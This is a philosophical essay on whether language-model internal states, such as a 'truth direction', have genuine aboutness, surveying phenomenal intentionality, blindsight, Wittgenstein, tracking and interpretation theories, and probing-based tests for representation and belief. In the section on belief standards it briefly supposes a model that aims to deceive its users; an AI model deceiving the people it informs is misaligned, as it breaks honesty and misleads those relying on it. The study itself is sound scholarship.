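Searle proposes that a nonconscious state gets its content from the conscious states it disposes the person to have. On his view, Ava's belief about Jospin is about Jospin because it can produce conscious thoughts about him. A network that is never conscious has no such disposition, so Searle's proposal gives its states no content. Helping to produce a sentence that makes a human reader think of Paris doesn't give a truth direction content either, because a page of a guidebook can also make a reader think of Paris, and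 nobody concludes that the page has beliefs.

This proposal has problems even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an objection from Christopher Peacocke with a man who regularly has non-sexist thoughts but behaves in sexist ways. It is natural to say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs despite his conscious thoughts. Behaviour seems to matter as well as conscious thought, as Levinstein and Herrmann also insisted for networks.

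Loar appeals to functional links instead, as do Terence Horgan and John Tienson. On their view, a nonconscious state gets its content from its connections to many conscious states, much as a word in a code might get its meaning from its place among words that already have meanings. If the connections must lie within one mind, a network without consciousness again has no conscious states to connect to. If they can extend to other minds, the network seems to have a better claim to content, since conscious people wrote its training text and read its answers. But it is hard to explain why these connections would give content to a direction inside the network as well as to the words it prints.

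An argument of Bourget's counts against such an extension. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that the low-level systems that carry out unconscious processing in people do not seem to have intentional states when we imagine them removed from the organism. Any aboutness they have plausibly comes from the conscious creature they belong to. A network might be like such a system, except that it never belonged to a creature.

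Kriegel's answer relies on an *ideal interpreter*, a perfectly rational being who knows all the facts about the world except which nonconscious states have which contents. A nonconscious state has a certain content if this interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter need only be possible, and only the interpreter has to be conscious, so the answer can apply to a network that has no experience of its own. Mendelovici and Bourget expect the interpreter's verdicts to match those of cognitive science, since both would respond to similar considerations. If so, good experimental evidence about a network would also be evidence about which contents the interpreter would ascribe to it.

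Some theories that appeal to interpretation are more restrictive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pautz defends a version in which a creature's sensory experiences and their causal roles determine what it is rational for the creature to believe, which in turn determines what it does believe. This procedure starts from experience, so it could not be applied to a network that has none.

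Mendelovici rejects all these routes. As Stratman explains, Mendelovici doubts that one state can pass aboutness to another, and thinks the proposed mechanisms would not create new instances of it. She makes a partial exception for what people ascribe to themselves. If someone takes their own passing thought to mean something more detailed, then it does mean that, *for them*. Mendelovici considers even this a lesser kind of representation, because it depends on who does the ascribing. If the exception were extended to networks, a researcher could give a direction a content simply by taking it to have one. But the researcher claims to have discovered something about the network, and a content that exists only for the researcher would not support that claim.

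Requiring self-ascription seems too demanding. Pautz imagines Lina, a child without language who lives alone on an island. She has beliefs about the objects around her, but she need not be disposed to have sophisticated thoughts about what her own states mean. He suggests that certain sensory experiences and rich dispositions to act are enough for belief. On this view, young children and animals would not have to interpret themselves to have beliefs, but they would still need experience.

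The philosopher Sam Coleman combines the claims that aboutness is based on mental qualities and that some mental states are unconscious, and suggests that the qualities which carry content can exist in unconscious form. If he is right, showing that a network is not conscious would not show that it lacks the qualities that give conscious thoughts their content. But it is hard to see how anyone could look for such qualities in a network, since nobody would experience them.

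### Whether consciousness would be enough

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that these problems would remain even if a network were conscious. He imagines someone carefully copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to him, even if they may mean something to an Egyptologist. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness and goal-directed action are not sufficient for *intrinsic* meaning, which a system has independently of any interpreter. The system would also need states that can be correct or incorrect by its own standards.

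The example shows less than this. The copier doesn't know what the hieroglyphs mean, but he sees them, and his experience is about the shapes on the wall. If he draws a beak facing the wrong way, he can notice the mistake. Phenomenal intentionality theorists can accept everything in the story, because they hold that conscious experiences are about things, not that every mark a conscious person makes has meaning for that person.

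The story does offer a useful warning that evidence of a network's consciousness would not establish what its truth direction was about. If a language model had experiences while it processed "The city of Paris is in France", they might have nothing to do with Paris, just as the copier's experiences have nothing to do with whatever the inscription reports. Researchers would also need to connect the direction with a particular experience and find out what that experience was of.

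Krzanowski adds that current language models lack intrinsic meaning because they optimise the prediction of text and have no commitment to truth. This argument is less convincing. He acknowledges that he is describing the training objective, not denying that the models have representational structure. But the objective does not determine what training produces, just as natural selection favours reproduction and has produced animals that can tell whether there is a hawk overhead.

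### Four kinds of nonconscious state

Mendelovici does not treat all nonconscious states alike. She asks whether a state is standing or occurrent, meaning that it is happening now. She also asks whether it belongs to the person or only to some part of her, such as her visual system, in which case it is *subpersonal*. *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* sets out what she says about the four combinations:

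| State | Example | Mendelovici's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, standing | Believing that the Acropolis is in Athens while thinking about something else | Not intentional; a disposition to ascribe the content to oneself |
| Subpersonal, standing | The visual system's built-in assumptions, rules of grammar | At most a tracking representation |
| Subpersonal, occurrent | Current information processing in the visual system | At most a tracking representation |
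| Personal, occurrent | The perceptions of a driver who arrives "on autopilot" | Probably conscious and intentional, though the person is unaware of it |

A network's activations are occurrent because they exist only while it processes an input. Its weights are more like standing states. Either could be personal only if the network has something that corresponds to a person. If it doesn't, both belong in the subpersonal rows, and the truth direction would be at best a tracking representation, like those in the early stages of human vision.

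The last row is more surprising because it covers human states that can guide behaviour without the person being able to report them. Mendelovici says that such states are probably conscious after all, though she could have said that they are not intentional.

### Blindsight

Patients with *blindsight* provide the best-known example. They have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often answer questions about what is there. In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and three colleagues described a patient, D.B., who was blind in most of the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex.

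The experimenters briefly showed D.B. stimuli in the blind area while he kept his eyes on a fixed point. Since he said he saw nothing, they asked him to guess, either by reaching for the place where something had appeared or by choosing between two answers, such as X and O. He reached quite accurately. He could also tell a vertical line from a horizontal or diagonal one, and an X from an O, if the stimuli were large enough. He was surprised when the experimenters told him how well he had done, and he insisted that he had only been guessing.

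Light scattering from the blind area onto a healthy part of D.B.'s visual field could have produced such results. Weiskrantz later tested this using the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. If scattered light explained the results, it should also have helped D.B. when a stimulus fell there, but he performed at chance.

Some state of D.B.'s brain therefore carried information about shapes and affected his answers, although he could not report seeing them. This is as close as humans come to the network's situation. On a functional theory, the state may well have been about the shape. On Searle's theory, it would matter whether the state could have produced a conscious experience. Kriegel's interpreter might ascribe content to the state because doing so makes sense of D.B.'s guesses.

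The case does not show which theory is right, because blindsight differs from ordinary sight in more than one way. Patients report no experience, but they also do not freely use the information in planning and acting, and usually reveal it only when asked to guess. So if someone feels that D.B.'s state was not really about an X, the reason could be that the state was not conscious or that it played such a limited role in his thinking.

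Whether the experience was absent is also disputed. D.B. sometimes said he had a feeling that the stimulus was smooth or jagged, although he denied seeing it. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight have poor but conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. Mendelovici and Bourget mention blindsight as a plausible case of consciousness that a person is unaware of. They do not extend this to all unconscious processing, because cognitive science posits too many kinds of inaccessible state for all of them to be plausibly conscious.

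If a person can have an experience without being aware of it, then a network's failure to report experiences is not good evidence that it has none. Someone who says that a network isn't conscious needs another reason, perhaps that it lacks the right biology or organisation. A defender of Mendelovici's view cannot treat the lack of reports as decisive evidence against experience in the network while discounting it in D.B.'s case.

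D.B.'s feelings of smoothness and jaggedness also bear on the content of his state. He chose correctly between X and O, but the experimenters had supplied those two answers, so a state that registered only corners would have been enough. His score shows that the state distinguished the stimuli, but not whether it represented either as a letter.

### Which kind the examples belong to

Philosophers discussing how names for kinds get their reference often present the qua problem as a problem about levels. A person who points to a tiger and introduces a word has also pointed to a cat, a mammal and an animal. If the word applies to "the same kind of thing as that", a lion may or may not qualify. Similarly, a conscious human thought about Paris is a conscious thought, a human mental state and a state that represents something. A network might have states of only the most general of these kinds,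 so the choice of level could decide whether "intentionality" applies to it.

Wittgenstein describes the basic difficulty in sections 28 to 30 of *Philosophical Investigations*. If someone defines "two" by pointing to two nuts, the learner can take the word to be a name for this group of nuts, and no additional pointing will rule out every misunderstanding. But Wittgenstein thinks an ostensive definition works when the word's role in the language is already clear. For example, saying that this *number* is called "two" helps a learner who already knows what a number is.

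The words "about" and "of" in Mendelovici's definition help with this preparation by directing attention away from how long a thought lasts or how pleasant it is. They also count against any level tied to being human, because people who say that a thought is about Paris don't mean to say anything about the thinker's species. They do much less to separate conscious aboutness from representation in general. Supporters of the definition can reply that the nature of the examples will settle this, as the nature of water settled whether ice is water. That works if investigators find one feature that explains why the examples seem to be about things. If they find two, a narrow one that only conscious states have and a broader one that conscious states share with networks, past uses of the word being defined may not determine which feature it refers to, in which case people would need two words.

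### The diary and the beetle

Section 258 of the *Investigations* challenges the idea that someone can fix a reference by attending inwardly. A man decides to write "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and he tries to impress the connection on himself by concentrating on the sensation. Wittgenstein objects that the man has no standard for using "S" correctly later. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so there is no difference between remembering the connection and only thinking he remembers it. The objection appears to apply to anyone who looks inward and says "By 'intentionality' I mean *that*".

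Even if F has a nature of its own, that nature supplies the missing standard only if the diarist's act of concentration connected "S" with one kind of sensation in the first place, and Wittgenstein doubts that it did. If it had, the diarist would be right whenever his sensation was of the same kind as the original, even if he could not check. A better reply for Mendelovici is that her definition is not private. Introspection directs her readers to instances of something they can already discuss, since they know how to say what a thought is about and can correct one another. If Ava says that she is thinking about Jospin but describes a different politician, a listener can point out that she has confused the two men.

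That reply leads to the beetle in section 293. Everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and no one can look inside anyone else's. The boxes might hold different things, the things might keep changing, and some boxes might even be empty. If the word "beetle" still had a use among these people, it would not be as the name of a thing. Similarly, if public talk gives "about" its meaning, the feature each person finds by introspection may play no part in that meaning, and someone could lack the feature and still use the word correctly.

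Wittgenstein argues against the view that "pain" names a private object that each person knows only from his own case. A defender of the definition does not have to accept that view. She can say that people's inner states affect what they say and do, and that human brains are similar enough to make it reasonable to expect similar states behind similar reports. The contents of the boxes would then help explain how people use the word, as the unseen structure of water helps explain why it boils. This answer is less helpful for networks. A language model learns to use "about" correctly from human text, so F may play no part in explaining its usage, and may even be absent.

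### Understanding other minds from one's own case

Another worry is that the word may not make sense when people apply it to something other than themselves. If Ava knows what aboutness is only by noticing it in her own thoughts, she has to understand aboutness elsewhere as the same thing in another place. Wittgenstein questions this use of "the same" in section 350, using the example of its being five o'clock on the sun. It explains nothing to say this means that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock, because our way of telling the time depends on where one is on the Earth.

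The comparison shows that "the same" is not enough by itself, but it does not show that aboutness is like the time of day. People also first encountered mass on Earth, and we can sensibly ask about the mass of the sun because physics specifies what it is for two things to have the same mass. Similarly, whether we can sensibly ask if a network state has F depends on what F is. If F is functional, a theory could specify the relevant organisation, but if F is phenomenal, Ava needs some idea of an experience that belongs to someone else.

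P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that a person can ascribe experiences to herself only if she also understands what it is to ascribe them to others. On this view, nobody starts with a concept of experience that applies only to herself and then has to extend it to others. But we ordinarily ascribe experiences to other creatures on the basis of what they do with their bodies and faces in a shared environment. Strawson's argument therefore helps us make sense of thoughts in other people and many animals, but it gives less guidance about a network that only produces text.

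### Definitions by example and the paradigm-case argument

A definition that relies on paradigm cases is easy to confuse with the *paradigm-case argument*, which was popular with some mid-twentieth-century philosophers. They inferred from the way people learn a word that the word must apply to something. Norman Malcolm used this kind of reasoning to defend common-sense claims against sceptics, and Antony Flew applied it to free will. Flew argued that people can learn the phrase "of his own free will" from cases such as a man who, under no pressure, marries the woman he wants to marry, so it cannot be right to say that nobody ever acts freely.

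J. W. N. Watkins's *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument* (1957) rejects this argument. The argument is clearly weak for words that imply more about their examples than a learner can observe. Villagers could teach their children the word "witch" by pointing to particular women, and the children could learn to use it as their parents do, even if none of the women had magical powers.

Mendelovici's definition does not depend on this inference, because it allows that the examples may have no suitable feature in common. Someone could accept the definition and still reach the extreme conclusion that people are tempted to say their thoughts are "about" things although nothing in the thoughts fits that description.

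The difference matters for networks because students now learn the word "represents" partly from artificial examples. A course on interpretability might introduce it with a unit that responds to vertical edges. If "represents" means only that the unit tracks edges and affects what the network does next, the example is a good one and measurements can confirm it. But teaching the word this way does not show that the unit has the feature people notice in their own thoughts. And even if philosophers took all their examples from human minds, that would not show that networks lack this feature.

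## Definitions that do not use introspection: causal role, tracking and interpretation

We can define belief or representation without introspection by stating what it does. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis described a general method for doing this, and two years later he applied it to mental states. The method produces a *theoretical-role definition*, in which a term refers to whatever plays a stated role in a theory.

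In Lewis's example, a detective tells the people gathered at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and then describes what each of them did. The listeners understand the name "X" straight away, because it refers to whoever did the things the story ascribes to X. If they find out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, they have found out who X, Y and Z are.

### A toy theory of belief

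Take a theory of two mental states: b, the belief that it is raining, and d, the desire to stay dry.

1. Rain falling in front of someone normally causes b.
2. A recent soaking normally causes d.
3. Someone who has both b and d normally takes an umbrella when going out.

Lewis's method joins the clauses into one sentence, T(b, d), and puts variables in place of the new terms, which gives T(x, y). The remaining words, such as "rain" and "umbrella", are ones people already understand. The definition is then:

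b and d = the one pair of states x and y such that T(x, y)

Clause 3 describes each state partly in terms of the other, so defining them separately would be circular. Defining both at once avoids this. If neuroscientists discovered that a brain state plays the role of x, that brain state would be the belief that it is raining.

Real theories are rarely right in every detail, so Lewis allowed a state to count if it fits most of the clauses. In the toy theory, that means any two of the three. Everyday psychology probably includes the clause that people who believe something can usually say that they do. A system that cannot introspect could fail this clause but satisfy most of the others, so its states could still count.

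The toy theory is too easy to satisfy. A hotel could install a machine with sensors for rain and wet coats, and a hatch that releases an umbrella when both have been triggered. Two switches inside the machine would play the roles of b and d, but few people would say that the machine believes anything. Adding clauses would help, such as a requirement that b combine with other beliefs to produce new ones, but nobody can write a clause for each of the endlessly many things to believe. A full theory needs a general rule for matching contents to states. Theories of tracking and theories of interpretation offer two kinds of rule.

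### Jones and his theory of thoughts

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars tells a story about how people could have begun with a theory of thoughts and learned to introspect them later. The people in the story can talk about objects and behaviour, and about what utterances mean, but have no words for inner thoughts. A man called Jones notices that people often act intelligently while saying nothing. To explain this, he supposes that episodes rather like speech occur inside them, and that these episodes sometimes end in talking aloud. He calls these episodes thoughts. Like statements, they mean something and can follow from one another, but Jones does not suppose that they involve a hidden tongue moving.

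Jones teaches the theory to his neighbours. At first Dick infers what he is thinking from his own behaviour, just as Tom infers it by watching him. Jones praises Dick's statements when Dick's behaviour supports them and corrects them when it does not. Eventually Dick can say what he is thinking without consulting his behaviour. People first used the theory's terms only to explain one another, but now they also use them to report their own thoughts.

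A researcher who posits a belief in a network is in the position Jones was in before he began training Dick. If Jones was right, Dick already had thoughts before he could report them, so the network's lack of reports is no objection to the researcher's claim. But the story assumes that Jones was right.

Roderick Chisholm objected, in letters that he and Sellars published in 1958, that speech has meaning only because it expresses thoughts. If so, the neighbours' talk depended from the start on the aboutness that Jones supposedly modelled on it. Sellars could agree that thoughts came first and caused the talk, and still claim that people could have the concept of meaningful speech before they had the concept of a thought. Mendelovici could accept the whole story as an account of how Dick learned the word, but still ask whether what Dick now notices in himself is what Jones posited.

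### Tracking and the frog

Tracking theories explain content by a relation between a state and the world. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. Smoke carries information about fire in roughly this way. Error is difficult to explain on this view, because if a frog's state could carry the content "fly" only when a fly was there, the frog could never be wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that Dretske's solution was to let the information a state carries during a learning period determine its content, so that later occurrences can be false. Other theorists require only that the state make p more probable.

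Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander appeal to biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, because pumping blood helped earlier hearts persist in the population. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating something even when it goes wrong.

A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a small lead pellet that an experimenter moves past it. In both cases the same kind of state in its visual system sets off the tongue. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all small, dark, moving things were edible insects. There are at least three candidates for what the state represents:

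| Content | Reason for choosing it | A frog that snaps at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Flies are what the frog's ancestors caught | Has made a mistake |
| Frog food, as Millikan's theory suggests | The systems that use the state succeed only if there is food | Has made a mistake |
| Small, dark, moving thing, as Neander argues for toads | The visual system has the function of responding to such things | Has represented the pellet correctly, but gets no meal |

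Evolution favoured the same frogs whichever of these is right, so the history of selection cannot show which one is. This is an example of *content indeterminacy*, where the facts about a state fit several contents equally well. Jerry Fodor tried to settle such cases by asking which causal connection depends on which. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, he held that painted mules can trigger a person's concept of a zebra only because zebras do. By this test, the frog's state seems to be about small dark things, since flies trigger it only because they are small and dark. That answer will not satisfy someone who thinks the frog is looking for food.

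One can also accept the indeterminacy. Perhaps nothing in the frog's life depends on the difference, and only people, who have separate words for flies and pellets, feel that there must be an answer. This is plausible for frogs but harder to accept for a truth direction, because researchers care a great deal whether a network registers what is true or what people usually write.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to the states of a language model, much as evolution does for animals. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce prediction errors. Unlike mutations, these changes aren't random, but the two authors think this makes no difference because both training and evolution set a standard for success. Their argument gives a reason to think that a truth direction has some function, but it doesn't show which one. A state that tracks what writers assert may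 be as useful for predicting text as one that tracks the truth, since assertion and truth coincide in most reference works.

Structural theories hold that a set of states represents a domain if relations among the states correspond to those in the domain, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that text-only models arrange colour words somewhat as people arrange colours by similarity. They concede that structure alone does not determine content, because several sets of things can stand in the same relations. The exchange of Mars and Venus described earlier is an extreme case.

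### Interpreting a stranger

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker without already knowing anything about the speaker's language or beliefs. Suppose Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it isn't. An interpreter can conclude that the sentence means that it is raining, but only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather. If Kurt were usually wrong about it, the same evidence would support a different meaning.

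Davidson therefore relied on a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this applies to obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. An interpreter would not start by assuming that a stranger is right about monetary policy.

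In 1974, Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. In Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter also attributes to Karl the mistakes that other people would have made with his evidence and training. If everyone who taught Karl said that the earth was flat, the best interpretation may well be that he believes it.

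Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes and means. This goes further than Kriegel's view, which appeals to an ideal interpreter only for nonconscious states. Davidson also accepted that several interpretations might fit equally well, and compared them to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison is reassuring only if the interpretations express the same facts in different ways. Interpreting a state as "it is true" and interpreting it as "people usually write it" do not meet this condition, because people may usually write a popular myth even though it is false.

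Davidson also argued that only creatures with language have beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discussed a dog that barks at an oak after chasing a cat. The oak may be the oldest tree in sight, but it is unclear whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree. To believe anything about trees, the dog would need many other beliefs about what trees are like, and nothing in its behaviour determines which ones it has.

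This shows at most that a dog's beliefs are hard to specify. Davidson's main argument is that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Someone who thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds none can be surprised, and Davidson thought surprise involves recognising that one's earlier belief was false. He held that creatures get this idea of being right or wrong about a shared world only by communicating with others.

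Many people will reject the first step, because an infant who looks for a toy in the wrong box seems to believe that the toy is there, whether or not she has the concept of belief. If Davidson is right, though, a system must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs, which is a heavy demand. An image classifier lacks the concept, so it would have no beliefs. A language model can write fluently about people changing their minds, but whether it has the concept is part of the question. Davidson's requirement is not quite a requirement to introspect, since Dick had the concept of a thought while he was still inferring his own thoughts from his behaviour.

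### Harding's conditions for representation

Researchers have begun to turn these theories into tests for networks. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and works out how to check them. In her framework, a system S performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs s and a measure of how good each output is. The earlier part of the system turns each input into an activation vector h(s), and the later part turns this vector into the output S(s). The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations over the task:

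h(D) = {h(s) : s is in D}

Let Z be a property of the inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The pattern h(D) represents Z if:

1. h(D) carries information about Z (information);
2. the system uses this information to perform D (use);
3. it is possible, at least in principle, for some h(s) to get Z wrong (misrepresentation).

Harding treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

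The measure of information is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before the activations are known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(Z | h) usually can't be calculated directly, but it is never larger than a probe's expected cross-entropy loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to correct labels. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number. Harding therefore counts the first condition as met if a probe succeeds.

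The second condition is harder to test, because a probe may read something that the later layers ignore. Harding's test is an intervention: make the vector less informative about Z, leave everything else in it alone, and see whether the output gets worse. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the vector, she uses probes as stand-ins for the ways in which they might. The intervention a has to satisfy the following inequality for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in:

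H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 99 per cent, its uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. An intervention that lowers the probability to 50 per cent raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. Harding suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than necessary, but she leaves open which ones qualify. It is also difficult to change one piece of information without affecting others. In "The man with the children waves at us", one vector may carry information about both nouns, so a change aimed at the first can disturb information about the second.

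Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a made-up case in which the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, the later layers processed the word as they would a verb, and changing its vector to indicate a noun should improve the judgement.

*Representation in large language models* (2025), which largely complements Harding's work, leaves out the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also criticises Harding for tying representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general.

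The frog's problem also arises in the formal version. Let Z be "true" and Z′ be "commonly asserted", and suppose that every sentence in D has the same label under both. A probe for Z is then also a probe for Z′, with the same loss, and every intervention has the same result for both. The tests cannot distinguish Z from Z′ until someone adds a sentence whose labels differ, such as a popular falsehood. A researcher who has thought of Z′ as a rival can add such a sentence in a few seconds, whereas a biologist cannot change the environment in which frogs evolved.

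Harding says she is concerned with subpersonal representations and wants to avoid the question of whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation, so a state that meets her conditions is a tracking representation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use a paraphrase of her conditions to say when activations count as a representation.

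### Four standards for belief

A state could represent whether a noun is singular or plural without being anything like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose separate standards for deciding whether an internal state that marks sentences as true or false counts as belief-like. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs work badly on it. Researchers can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which event would win them a dollar, but a language model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number in the model's activations.

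*Accuracy* means that the state should usually be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that its beliefs be reasonable given its training, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity, but reasonableness is much harder to test. The drawback of accuracy is that the test sentences have to be settled and uncontroversial, and true sentences of this kind tend also to be easy to verify online and widely accepted.

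*Coherence* means that the state should be consistent with logic and with what sentences mean. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. This consistency should extend to combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence is not enough by itself, because the sentences that are true in an imaginary world also form a coherent set.

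*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers, people and other subjects. If it did, researchers could find out what a model believes about questions they cannot answer. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and admit that a model might keep track of the truth in a more piecemeal way. We would still say that Ava has beliefs if her brain stored facts about cities and facts about numbers differently. So if a model lacks uniformity, that is evidence that its beliefs would be hard to read, but only weak evidence that it has none.

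*Use* means that the model should rely on the state when deciding what to output, as people rely on their beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If someone pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, this suggests that the state was guiding its answer. The case resembles clause 3 of the toy theory and has the same complication, which is that a belief's effects depend on what else is going on in the system. For example, a model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but its answers will be quite different from those of a model that aims to inform.

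A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and none of the standards requires the model to report or notice the state. A state that met all four would still need further tests to show that it was about truth rather than, say, expert agreement. The use standard is of limited help in distinguishing the two, because advice based on what experts agree on is usually good.

### From concepts to propositions

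Many interpretability results concern single concepts, such as a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should also try to identify *propositional attitudes*, such as believing a proposition, desiring that it be true or having some degree of confidence in it. A researcher who knows only that the directions for Paris and France are both active can't tell whether the model believes that Paris is in France, doubts it or is writing a quiz question about it.

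Chalmers challenges researchers to build a *thought logger*, a system that records as many of an AI system's propositional attitudes as possible over time. One entry might record the goal of winning a game of chess. He notes that Lewis's work on radical interpretation already contains a possible format for the entries. More ambitious versions would add the system's reasons for each attitude, or the mechanism responsible for it. For people, only piecemeal versions exist, based mostly on behaviour.

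A thought logger would depend on a theory of content. Its designers would have to decide whether an entry should read "Paris is in France" or "writers say that Paris is in France", and recording the activations in more detail would not settle the choice. The log could also be accurate even if the system had no access to the logged states, as a medical monitor can record a sleeping patient's pulse.

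### Abstracting from how human content is fixed

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from externalist theories such as Kripke's and Putnam's, on which the content of people's words depends partly on their surroundings and history. These theories were developed for humans. A typical account of a name begins with someone who sees a baby and intends to name her, but a computer program that scores loan applicants cannot see and may not have intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose to look for a more abstract pattern that includes the human case, and then to ask whether the program fits it too. For example, if a person's stored information is about whoever is its main source, the same might be true of a program's file on an applicant, even though no perception was involved.

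Abstracting from the human case is a sensible way to keep human peculiarities out of the definition of content, but it requires deciding which features are peculiarities. If consciousness is one, the definition can leave it out, and networks may qualify as having content. Phenomenal intentionality theorists, however, believe consciousness is what makes human content possible, so on their view leaving it out would remove something essential. The method needs an independent reason for choosing which features to leave out, just as a definition by examples needs a reason for choosing one level of generality.

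Philosophers including Steffen Koch and Wheeler have debated whether the names in a chatbot's output refer, which raises a similar issue. On Kripke's account, a speaker who has never met Aristotle can refer to him because the name has passed from person to person in a chain that leads back to him. Koch argues that a model can join such a chain through its training text. But Kripke also requires each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the chain. If a model has no intentions, either it fails this requirement or the requirement is a feature of human speakers that a general account of reference can leave out. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words could have meaning because the model belongs to a linguistic community, whatever its psychology.

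Even if the names refer, that doesn't settle questions about the model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to a person who says French sentences phonetically without knowing French. He has beliefs whether or not the sentences mean anything when he says them.

### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026) bring most of these theories together. They draw five conditions on representation from the literature: that internal states carry information, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They argue that language models satisfy each condition to a considerable degree. They accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of the conditions slightly, because they think representation may come in degrees.

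They are much less confident about beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. According to *interpretationists* such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Software agents that break a job into steps, run tests and revise their plans fit this description rather well. But the agents' goals come from the user's instructions, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

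Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to attribute a single set of goals to the model. One possible answer is that each conversation involves a different agent, such as one that wants to win at chess and another that is trying to write a poem. Another is that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The second answer needs independent support, because an interpreter with enough freedom to choose a hidden goal can make almost any behaviour look consistent.

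Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske hold that having beliefs and desires requires internal states with the right content and the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think such states are easier to investigate in models, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. But a state that guides answers under one prompt and not under another may not play the role of a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on whether models have beliefs and desires inconclusive.

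They also set aside theories that base representation on primitive phenomenal properties, since it is hard to say whether an AI system could have those. They therefore argue only that, if one of the naturalistic theories they survey is correct, there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. This evidence does not show that any of those theories is correct.

### The hard and easy problems of aboutness

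Mendelovici and Bourget argue in *Facing up to the hard problem of intentionality* (2023) that theories of this sort risk changing the subject. The hard problem of aboutness is to explain the feature that people notice when they think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup. The easy problems include explaining the representations that brain scientists posit and the aboutness used in everyday explanations of behaviour. A solution to an easy problem might also solve the hard one, but only if the two phenomena are the same, which has to be shown.

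They require a theory of the noticed feature to appeal to facts that are sufficient for the feature, and to predict correctly what people represent. They think current naturalistic theories have trouble with both. It is hard to see why tracking something should amount to having a thought about it, and their argument about colour counts against the theories' predictions.

In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, a reply on the Brains Blog, Piccinini defends the theory that intentional states are internal representations with suitable functional roles and contents. He argues that much intentionality is unconscious, so it makes sense to explain the unconscious kind first and bring in consciousness where needed. He points to progress on Brentano's puzzle of thoughts about things that do not exist. On his account, the brain can recombine representations it already has, perhaps of a horse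 and of wings, while keeping track of how far the result departs from its background model of the world. He does not regard the demand for sufficiency as a real problem, because whatever explains intentionality is automatically sufficient for it.

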